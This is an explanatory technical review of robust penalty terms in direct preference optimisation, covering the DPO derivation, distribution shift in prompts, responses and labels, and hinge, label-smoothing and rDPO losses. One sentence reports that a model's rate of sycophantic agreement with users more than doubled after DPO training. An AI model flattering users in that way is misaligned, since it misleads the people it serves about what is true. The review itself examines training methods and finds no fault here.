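# Robust penalty terms in preference optimisation of language models under distribution shift

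## Preference losses, the reference policy and distribution shift

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response an annotator (a person or another model) preferred. A loss function gives each pair a number that is small when the model ranks the responses as the label does, and training lowers the average. The pairs come from particular prompts, models and annotators, but the model's later users bring other prompts and tastes. This mismatch is called distribution shift. One type of defence adds a penalty to the loss that grows when the model's fit depends on features of the pairs that may not hold elsewhere. Many of these penalties have a kink, a point where the slope jumps, and this kink affects what the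 penalty does to the trained model.

The usual starting point is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now use it routinely. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), DPO is the fourth of five post-training stages, after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good example answers) and reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online variant, in which the model samples two responses during training and a separate reward model ranks them.

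### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

The derivation starts with a simple model of the annotator. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

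Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the labels. They then train the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses, to earn high reward while staying near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference policy is normally the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is

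$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and the policy should keep some diversity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the term, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response.

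This objective has an exact solution. Collecting its terms turns it into minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. That distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In other words, the optimal policy takes the reference policy's odds between two responses and multiplies them by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, with $\Delta r$ the reward gap. If the reference policy is indifferent and the gap is 1, then $\beta = 1$ gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and $\beta = 0.1$ gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, accordingly describe $\beta$ as a temperature.

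Rafailov and colleagues then solved the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same amount to both rewards in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores such additions. What remains is a difference of log-ratios, the margin. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,

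$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

and the DPO loss is minus the log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the observed label:

$$\varphi(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big).$$

Training minimises the average of $\varphi(m)$ over the pairs and needs no separate reward model. It normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

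The gradient weight measures how strongly a pair influences the policy update. It is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, which for DPO is $-\varphi'(m) = \sigma(-m)$.

| Margin $m$ | Probability given to the label, $\sigma(m)$ | Loss $\varphi(m)$ | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

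A pair that the policy orders wrongly gets about seven times the weight of a pair it orders correctly by the same amount. The weight times $\beta$ scales a step that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

However, a margin is only a difference, so a large one does not imply that the policy has become more likely to write the preferred response. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) lists the ways a margin can grow, including one in which both responses lose probability but the rejected one loses it faster.

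The equivalence with RLHF also depends on optimising over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. Ji and colleagues argue that in this case DPO minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF, and so spreads probability across the optimal policy's peaks, whereas RLHF would concentrate on the main ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that the log-ratio is also unreliable for responses that have very low probability under the reference policy.

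### Why β alone does not stop the drift

For a pair with a one-sided label, $\beta$ does not keep the policy near the reference, even though it came from the KL term. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is positive at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it.

Compare a soft label $q$, an estimated probability that the first response is preferred. The expected loss is then

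$$q\,\varphi(m) + (1-q)\,\varphi(-m),$$

with $m$ measured in favour of the first response. Its slope is $\sigma(m) - q$, so it has a minimum at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.55$ the best margin is 0.20, for $q = 0.8$ it is 1.39, and for $q = 0.99$ it is 4.60. As $q$ approaches 1 it goes to infinity. The coefficient $\beta$ enters only when one converts a margin into a change of log-ratio, by dividing $m$ by $\beta$, and an infinite margin divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite.

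Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if annotators always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the optimal policy gives $y'$ zero probability, whatever the strength of the KL term. Small samples worsen the problem because they can look unanimous when the population is not. If 80% of people would prefer $y$, three independent annotators will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and with a single annotator per pair every label is one-sided.

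In actual training the margins stay finite. The gradient weight shrinks as a margin grows: if an optimiser moved each margin separately at a speed proportional to its weight, going from 2 to 4 would take about six times as long as going from 0 to 2. Pairs also share the network's parameters, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly act as soft labels. And developers stop training early. But these brakes depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the mix of pairs, and none of them is the KL term doing its job. Even a finite margin can be a large move. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 2 means that the log-ratios differ by 20, which multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by about 485 million. (Spread over a response of 200 tokens, that is a change of only 0.1 per token, which is why such numbers are less absurd than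 they look.)

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from the problem because its reward model underfits. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but a regularised reward model returns finite ones, so the KL term can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this accidental protection. They propose replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target. *Ministral 3* instead uses a reward model's estimate of each preference's probability as a soft label, and adjusts that model's temperature to calibrate the estimates. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same change.

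Some current recipes, such as that of *Olmo 3* (2025), instead pair a model's completions with clearly worse ones, on the reasoning that the gap in quality provides the learning signal. If almost everyone would agree with such labels, they are close to the unanimous case, in which the KL term has the least effect. Using such pairs need not be a mistake, because a proof that one reader finds worse may well be worse for every reader. Where opinions differ, a soft label gives a finite margin, but that margin is right only for the people whose opinions went into $q$.

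### Four places where the data can shift

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the distribution behind a preference dataset as a product. Someone draws a prompt, a model writes two responses to it, and an annotator labels them:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, z) = \mu(x)\;\pi_o(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_o(y_2 \mid x)\;P(z \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

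where $z$ is the label and $\pi_o$ is the model that wrote the responses. Each factor can change after training, and the label factor hides a further quantity, the mix of people doing the labelling.

Prompts in deployment can differ from those in the preference data, as when a developer collects pairs about recipes and homework but users ask about their tenancy agreements. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) takes this shift as its main case. Training on one kind of prompt can alter behaviour on another kind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after its DPO stage.

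Distribution shift can occur in the responses. For example, the preference pairs may contain one-paragraph answers from an older model while the new model writes two pages, so no annotator has compared two long answers. Training causes some of this shift, because the policy's responses move away from those in the dataset as it learns. Online variants of DPO counter it by sampling new pairs from the current policy, and *Ministral 3* reports that this aligned its models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. However, the reward model that ranks the new responses can also make errors on text unlike its training data.

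Preference shift occurs when the prompt and responses stay the same but the probability of each preference label changes. For example, annotators in one country might prefer a casual greeting for a new manager, while users in another would prefer a formal one. Xu and colleagues list geography, demographics, linguistic patterns and cultural trends as causes, and Mandal and colleagues add that people's preferences may drift over time.

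**Population groups.** Suppose a homework helper's annotators are 80% pupils and 20% parents, and that 90% of pupils but only 20% of parents prefer the quick answer to the worked explanation. The pooled preference for the quick answer is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. If parents later make up 80% of the users, it falls to 0.34, so the majority preference reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. In pooled data this looks the same as a shift in labels, and distinguishing the two requires a record of who gave each label. The groups may well send different prompts too, in which case $\mu(x)$ also changes with the mix.

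### From a worst case to a penalty

Nobody knows in advance which shift will occur. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) therefore has the developer state how large a shift to allow for, and then trains against the worst one within that limit. With $\ell(z;\theta)$ now standing for the loss of the policy with parameters $\theta$ on a whole labelled pair $z$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \,:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

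Here $P_0$ is the training distribution and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The distributions that satisfy the constraint form the uncertainty set, and the bound $\rho$ is its radius. A radius of zero gives ordinary training.

The choice of $D$ determines what kind of shift the set contains. The KL divergence only allows reweighting examples that already have some probability under $P_0$. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability moves between examples and how far, so it also allows examples that are missing from the data, provided they lie close to existing ones. Xu and colleagues built a version of DPO on each. Mandal and colleagues mainly used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

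A case with two outcomes shows how the inner maximum can turn into a penalty. Let a share $1-q$ of prompts concern cookery, with average loss $a$, and a share $q$ concern law, with average loss $b$. With only two outcomes, the total variation distance is simply the change in $q$. The worst case moves as much probability as the radius allows towards the outcome with the higher loss, so as long as the shares stay between 0 and 1,

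$$\max_{|q'-q| \le \rho} \big[(1-q')\,a + q'\,b\big] = \underbrace{(1-q)\,a + q\,b}_{\text{ordinary loss}} + \underbrace{\rho\,|a-b|}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

If $q = 0.2$, $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the ordinary loss is 0.42, the penalty is 0.06 and the worst case is 0.48. A different model with a loss of 0.45 on both subjects is worse on the training mix, but its worst case is also 0.45, so DRO selects it. This model fits cookery questions, which are most of the data, less well, with a loss of 0.45 instead of 0.3.

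How much shift a radius allows depends on the distance used. Under Mandal and colleagues' $\chi^2$ distance (half the average squared relative change in probability), a radius of $\rho = 0.1$ lets the share $q$ of law questions move by $\sqrt{2\rho q(1-q)} \approx 0.18$ instead of 0.10, which raises the penalty from 0.06 to about 0.11.

The same arithmetic applies when the two outcomes are the two possible preference labels for a single pair. Their losses, $\varphi(m)$ and $\varphi(-m)$, differ by exactly $m$, so the penalty becomes $\rho|m|$, which is proportional to the size of the margin. Other uncertainty sets lead to penalties on the loss's sensitivity to wording, or to extra weight on pairs with high loss.

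All of these involve a maximum, which can create a kink. The function $|a-b|$ is the larger of $a-b$ and $b-a$. At $a = b$, the worst case switches from one subject to the other, so the slope jumps. A hinge, $\max(0,t)$, has a similar kink at $t = 0$. Many robust objectives have kinks, but not all do, because a maximum over many distributions can be smooth.

A penalty with a kink at zero can hold a solution exactly there, which a smooth penalty generally cannot. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(t-0.3)^2$ is lowest at $t = 0.3$, but adding $\lambda|t|$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ moves the minimum to exactly zero. At $t = 0$ the loss falls at rate 0.3 as $t$ increases, while the penalty rises at rate 0.5 in either direction, so any step away from zero increases the total. The minimum stays at zero as long as the slope of the loss there is no larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. The smooth penalty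 $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$ has zero slope at $t = 0$, so it cannot offset the slope of the loss there. The minimum is then at $0.3/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.2 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 0.003 for $\lambda = 100$. When $t$ is the margin of a preference pair, a solution at exactly zero means that the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses, as though the pair had no label.

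## Deciding which shift to guard against

Researchers often describe the worst case in a robust objective as the work of an adversary who alters the data. Before building a penalty, the developer has to decide which parts of the data this adversary may alter. Protecting against a shift that never happens makes the model fit the real pairs somewhat less well, with no benefit. Four recent papers each make this choice differently.

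### What each method lets the adversary change

Xu and colleagues let the adversary change the prompt, both responses and the label together, but the shift they say they are worried about is narrower. In their opening example, only the labels change, because the training population favours one response and the test population favours the other. The wide uncertainty set does have a practical advantage, because it can be drawn around the whole dataset without knowing whose preferences are whose. Preference datasets usually mix many people's tastes and do not record this.

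Mandal and colleagues are mainly concerned with shifts in prompts, but only part of their method isolates such shifts. In their robust version of RLHF, the policy-training step varies only the prompts, because the current policy generates new responses to them. In their robust version of DPO, the adversary reweights complete training examples, each with its prompt, preferred response and rejected response. The algorithm gives more weight to the high-loss pairs in each batch, whether the loss is high because the prompt is unusual or because the label is wrong. It cannot add prompts that are missing from the data.

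*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) guards only against shift in the preference labels. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts with a soft label $q$ for each pair and lets the adversary change it by a limited amount, but keeps the prompts and responses as they were in training.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets three separate radii, which limit how far the adversary can shift the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the labels. A developer who trusts the prompts can set their radius to zero and keep the other two. The responses have no radius because the dataset fixes them. The developer has to choose more numbers with this method and needs enough data from every group. For a simplified class of policies, Jian and Yang prove a bound on the error in the trained parameters that shrinks roughly as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number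 of pairs in the smallest group. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as many pairs from that group, which is a reason not to divide annotators into too many groups.

### The argument for protecting only the labels

Kim and colleagues object that joint protection is too cautious. An adversary that can alter everything may put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses, and the policy is then trained to reduce losses on cases that users will hardly ever encounter. They add that the joint problem is hard to solve exactly, so earlier methods approximate it, whereas the label-only problem has an exact solution that takes almost no computation.

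How serious the over-caution is depends on the distance that defines the uncertainty set. A KL set only reweights the training pairs, so the unlikely prompts it covers are rare prompts from the training data, not invented ones. Mislabelled pairs are a more practical concern, because they tend to have high losses and so receive more weight.

Kim and colleagues argue that labels are the part of the data that stays uncertain. They reason that developers control how prompts and responses are collected, so uncertainty about these falls as the dataset grows, and that iterative versions of DPO keep refreshing them. Labels stay uncertain because automated judges make errors, people have different tastes, and the same annotator may answer differently on another day.

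This reasoning confuses sampling error with distribution shift. Sampling error is uncertainty about the training distribution, and more data reduces it for both labels and prompts. With $k$ independent votes on a pair, the standard error of $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/k}$, which for $q = 0.7$ falls from 0.46 with one vote to 0.05 with a hundred. Annotators still disagree after a hundred votes, but a soft label of 0.7 already represents that disagreement. Distribution shift is the difference between the training data and deployment, and more data from the same source does not reduce it for either labels or prompts. For example, the developer learns nothing about tenancy agreements by collecting a million more recipe questions.

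So the case for labels alone holds for only some projects. It fits one of Kim and colleagues' own experiments well. In that experiment, each prompt is a health worker's instruction, such as to prioritise young and low-income people, and each response is a formula for deciding who receives a limited number of phone calls from a maternal health programme. The prompts follow a narrow pattern that the developer knows in advance. The labels are doubtful because judging a formula means working out which calls it would lead to.

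### Where label-only protection fails

**New subjects.** In the earlier example of cookery and law questions, the adversary in DPO-PRO can alter the labels of the law pairs but not their share of the data. If that share grows from 20% to 80% in deployment, the average loss rises from 0.42 to 0.78, a shift the training objective does not account for. Label protection may still help a little because it keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on every subject, but it does not focus training on law.

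A wider set can help if the training data contain some law pairs. If they contain none, no distribution in a KL set includes any, whatever the radius. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general weakness of KL-type divergences, which can become undefined or uninformative when two distributions barely overlap. The Wasserstein distance still works then, but someone must define how far apart two prompts are.

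In practice, transport-based methods make only small moves. Jian and Yang perturb a prompt's embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent it) but keep its two responses and its label. If a recipe question were moved to tenancy law, its candidate answers would still be two recipes. Jian and Yang acknowledge that such perturbations may miss some of the ways real prompts vary. Covering a subject that is absent from the training pairs requires collecting new ones.

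DPO-PRO lets a soft label $q$ move by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, that is 0.16 at $q = 0.5$, 0.09 at $q = 0.9$ and nothing at $q = 1$. This rule makes sense if unanimous labels are reliable, but agreement among annotators is not evidence about people who weren't asked. If ten annotators in one country all choose the casual greeting, DPO-PRO leaves that pair unprotected, whatever users elsewhere would choose. For developers who want to protect such pairs, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a label of 1 with $1-\epsilon$. Jian and Yang's label radius applies directly to yes-or-no labels by allowing a set fraction of them to flip.

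In the homework example, the mix of groups changed when parents replaced pupils as the main users, and support for the quick answer fell from 0.76 to 0.34. To cover the fall on this pair, DPO-PRO needs a radius $\rho$ of about 0.97. At that radius, the adversary can bring every pair with a soft label between 0.15 and 0.85 to an even split, including pairs on which pupils and parents agree. This removes most of the information in the labels. Where the groups are recorded, a radius on the group mix covers the same shift without altering the labels within each group.

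Jian and Yang's experiments give little support to the view that labels should be protected first. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, protecting only the prompts gave 85.0% accuracy under a simulated preference shift, against 83.3% for protecting only the labels. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, the two methods were almost equally accurate. These results are averages over three runs. The benchmark's prompt shift only replaced words with synonyms, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompts on new subjects.

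### How far real preferences differ

The case for guarding against preference shift depends on the claim that the people who use a model want different things from the people who labelled its training pairs. This claim is very plausible, but none of the four papers measures the difference. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work to support it and then simulate the shift. In one experiment, they label pairs with a weighted mixture of two reward functions, one for anger and one for fear, and test the policy under other weights. Jian and Yang simulate preference shift in a similar way.

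Kim and colleagues instead simulate a shift by flipping each preference with a fixed probability. A pair that 90% of people would decide one way gets a soft label of 0.66 at a flip rate of 0.3, and 0.42 at a rate of 0.6. The lower rate weakens preferences and the higher rate reverses them, in each case by the same proportion for every pair. Real populations are more likely to differ sharply on some pairs, such as those about greetings, and hardly at all on others, such as those about arithmetic. A method could do well against uniform flipping and still fail on the few topics where two populations disagree.

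Mandal and colleagues test on real datasets they did not train on, but the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in who judged them, so a change in accuracy cannot show how much preferences changed. Developers therefore have to use their own data to estimate the size of a real preference shift and choose a sensible radius for it.

### A diagnostic procedure

Developers can test for a shift in prompts by training a classifier to tell prompts in the training pairs from prompts in deployment logs, or in a pilot if the model is not yet in use. With equal numbers of prompts from each source and an accuracy of $a$ on held-out prompts, the total variation distance between the sources is at least $2a - 1$, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% gives no evidence of a shift, while 80% implies a distance of at least 0.6. The classifier may be relying on something trivial,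 such as a standard opening line in the logs, so it is worth reading the prompts it was most confident about. These also show whether deployment brings new subjects or only new wording. The same test detects a shift in responses when it is run on the responses in the pairs and the policy's current responses.

**Measure agreement by group.** Give the same pairs to at least two annotators from each group. For each pair, compare how often two people from the same group agree with how often two people from different groups agree. If shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two groups prefer the first response, the expected difference is

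$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[p_A^2 + (1-p_A)^2 + p_B^2 + (1-p_B)^2\big]}_{\text{agreement within groups}} - \underbrace{\big[p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)\big]}_{\text{agreement across groups}} = (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

For the pupils (0.9) and parents (0.2), agreement averages 0.75 within groups and 0.26 across them. The difference is 0.49, and its square root is the gap of 0.7 between the groups. If both groups are split 55 to 45, agreement is low within and across groups, but the difference is zero. The pair is then a close call for everyone, and a soft label is enough.

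Averaging this difference over many pairs estimates the mean squared gap between the groups. With 400 pairs and two annotators per group, the standard error is below 0.04. This is precise enough to detect large disagreements, but a typical gap of 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the average and could go unnoticed. Computing the average separately for each topic therefore helps.

Two shortcuts do not work here. Asking an automated judge the same question several times, as Kim and colleagues did ten times per pair in their health experiment, measures the judge's inconsistency, so a judge with a steady bias will show no uncertainty. Forming groups by clustering the text, as Jian and Yang did for one benchmark, puts two people who disagree about the same pair in the same cluster.

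To test for a shift between groups, a team can train without one group's pairs and test on them, then repeat with a random set of pairs of the same size. If accuracy is clearly lower on the group than on the random set, the group differs in a way that matters to the policy. To test for a shift over time, the team can train on the older pairs and test on the latest few months. A drop in accuracy could come from new prompts or from changed preferences. To separate these causes, current annotators from the same population can relabel a sample of the old pairs. If their labels match the old ones about as well as two old labels for the same pair matched each other, preferences have not changed, and the prompts or responses are the more likely cause.

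The results point to different penalties, and sometimes to none.

| Symptom | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagree, but equally within and across groups | Soft labels; add a penalty on large margins if few people voted on each pair |
| Labels differ between periods, or future users may differ from the annotators in unknown ways | A penalty on large margins that also covers unanimous pairs |
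| Recorded groups disagree and their future mix is unknown | Extra weight on the group with the highest loss |
| Deployment prompts cover the same subjects in different wording | A penalty on sensitivity to wording |
| Some deployment subjects are rare in the training pairs | Reweighting to the deployment mix if it is known, and towards high-loss pairs if not |
| Some deployment subjects are absent from the training pairs | New pairs on those subjects |
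| The policy's responses no longer resemble those in the pairs | New pairs sampled from the current policy |
| No test finds a difference | Ordinary DPO, with soft labels where available |

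## Penalising large margins when preferences may change

If preferences change after training, the policy does worst on the pairs where it has learned the largest margins. Reversing a pair's label raises its loss by exactly its margin $m$, so protecting against preference shift amounts to penalising the size of the margin. Jian and Yang derive such a penalty for yes-or-no labels, and Kim and colleagues derive one for soft labels. Both penalties add one term to the DPO loss.

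### A hinge for yes-or-no labels

Jian and Yang let the adversary reverse a pair's label with some probability $\varepsilon$, which can be at most $\rho$. The expected loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m) + \varepsilon\,\varphi(-m) = \varphi(m) + \varepsilon\,\big[\varphi(-m) - \varphi(m)\big].$$

The bracket is simpler than it looks:

$$\varphi(-m) - \varphi(m) = \log\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}} = \log e^{m} = m.$$

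So the expected loss is $\varphi(m) + \varepsilon m$. This is a straight line in $\varepsilon$, and its highest point is at one end. If $m$ is positive, the adversary uses its whole allowance and sets $\varepsilon = \rho$. If $m$ is negative, the policy already ranks the pair against its label, so a reversal would lower the loss and the adversary leaves the label alone. The worst case is

$$\varphi(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

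The earlier calculation with two outcomes gave an absolute value, because the adversary could move probability in either direction. A yes-or-no label starts at certainty and can only become less certain, which leaves a hinge. (Every pair starts training exactly at the kink, so it matters how the software handles the slope there.)

For positive $m$ the slope of this loss is $\rho - \sigma(-m)$. It is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \rho$, which gives the best margin

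$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \qquad \text{for } 0 < \rho < \tfrac12.$$

When $\rho$ is at least one half, the loss increases as the margin $m$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the best margin is zero.

| Radius $\rho$ | Best margin | Difference in log-ratios at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite minimum | unbounded |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
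| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

Even a small radius replaces an infinite target with a finite one and makes $\beta$ effective again. With $\rho = 0.1$, the log-ratios should differ by 22 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

Training usually stops before the policy reaches the margin that minimises the loss. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a finite number of steps for this reason. A radius of 0.01 hardly affects a pair whose margin only reaches 2, since it lowers the gradient weight there from 0.12 to 0.11. A radius of 0.1 lowers the weight to 0.02, so the margin has almost stopped growing by then.

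The hinge gives every pair the same target, whether the label marks an arithmetic error or a slightly stiff greeting. The squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also uses one target for all pairs. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that this target is a margin of one half, which would correspond to a hinge with $\rho \approx 0.38$.

Pairs with several votes are an exception. Suppose the dataset keeps each vote as a separate example, and a share $q > 1/2$ of a pair's votes favours the first response. Jian and Yang do not discuss this case, but their formula implies that the best margin $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = (1-\rho)\,q$ if $(1-\rho)\,q > 1/2$, and that $m = 0$ otherwise. With $\rho = 0.1$, the best margin is 0.94 for a pair with 80% support and zero for a pair with 55% support.

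One can read $\rho$ as the share of labels that future users would reverse. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, from both human and model annotators. Radii in that range give best margins from 1.39 down to 0.41. This range is only a rough guide, since annotators' error rate is weak evidence of how many preferences will differ among new users.

### How the hinge differs from label smoothing

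Label smoothing is an older technique for noisy labels. It replaces a label of 1 with $1-\rho$, so that training fits a soft label instead of a certain one. Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed it for preference pairs as conservative DPO. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the resulting loss is an ordinary cross-entropy between the policy's implied preference probabilities and the smoothed label. By the identity above, it is also DPO with a linear term:

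$$(1-\rho)\,\varphi(m) + \rho\,\varphi(-m) = \varphi(m) + \rho m.$$

For positive margins, this is the same as Jian and Yang's loss. A team that already uses label smoothing with a rate of 0.1 gets the same protection on correctly ranked pairs as it would from a hinge with radius 0.1, and the same best margin of 2.20.

The two losses differ only on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, where the smoothing term $\rho m$ is negative and lowers the loss, while the hinge term is zero. At $m = -2$, the gradient weight is 0.88 with the hinge, but with smoothing it falls to 0.78 for $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.58 for $\rho = 0.3$. So label smoothing also slows the correction of mistakes. If $\rho$ exceeds one half, the smoothed loss has its minimum at a negative margin and trains the policy to prefer the rejected response, whereas the hinge loss has its minimum at a margin of zero.

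Whether it is good to correct mistakes at full strength depends on why the policy and the label disagree. The policy may be wrong, but the label may be wrong too. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from a model in which each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The exact loss under that model is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

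Moving the logarithm inside the average gives label smoothing as an upper bound on this loss. The bound behaves quite differently from the exact loss on badly ranked pairs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = -5$, the gradient weight is 0.05 for the exact loss, 0.89 for label smoothing and 0.99 for the hinge. The exact loss treats a label that strongly contradicts the policy as probably flipped, so the label has little influence. The hinge gives such a label as much influence as plain DPO does, so although it guards against future reversals, it offers no defence against mislabelled pairs that the policy currently ranks the other way.

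### Correcting known noise pushes margins up

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a loss for mislabelled pairs that changes the margins in the opposite direction. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), assumes that the developer knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$, and uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m) - \varepsilon\,\varphi(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \varphi(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

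The linear term now has a minus sign, so it rewards large margins. It is meant to undo the average effect of the flips. Suppose everyone truly prefers the first response, so a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels are correct and a share $\varepsilon$ are flipped. The linear terms from the correct labels add up to $-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and those from the flipped labels to $+\varepsilon^2 m/(1-2\varepsilon)$, for a total of $-\varepsilon m$. The flips raise the average DPO loss by $+\varepsilon m$, so the two effects cancel and leave the loss on clean labels.

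The gradient weights show how far apart the methods are. All of the rates below are 0.1.

| Margin $m$ | DPO | Hinge | Label smoothing | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

A negative weight means training pulls the margin back down. With rDPO the weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 2 at 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO also pushes harder in the wrong direction on the flipped pairs. It relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, so it needs more data. For a simplified class of policies, they estimate that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

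Take a pair on which 90% of people prefer the first response, and suppose that 30% of the labels then flip. The data show 66% support. If the dataset contains many votes on this pair and every method uses a rate of 0.3, the best margins are as follows:

- 0.66 for DPO, which fits the observed 66%
- 0.26 for label smoothing
- 0 for the hinge
- 2.20 for rDPO, which recovers the original 90%

rDPO gives the right answer if the deployed model serves the same people and the only change is that the labelling errors are gone. But the same labels can arise without any errors, when a third of people prefer the second response. rDPO then turns ordinary disagreement into near-unanimity. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it pushes the margin towards infinity on every pair where at least 70% of labels favour the same response.

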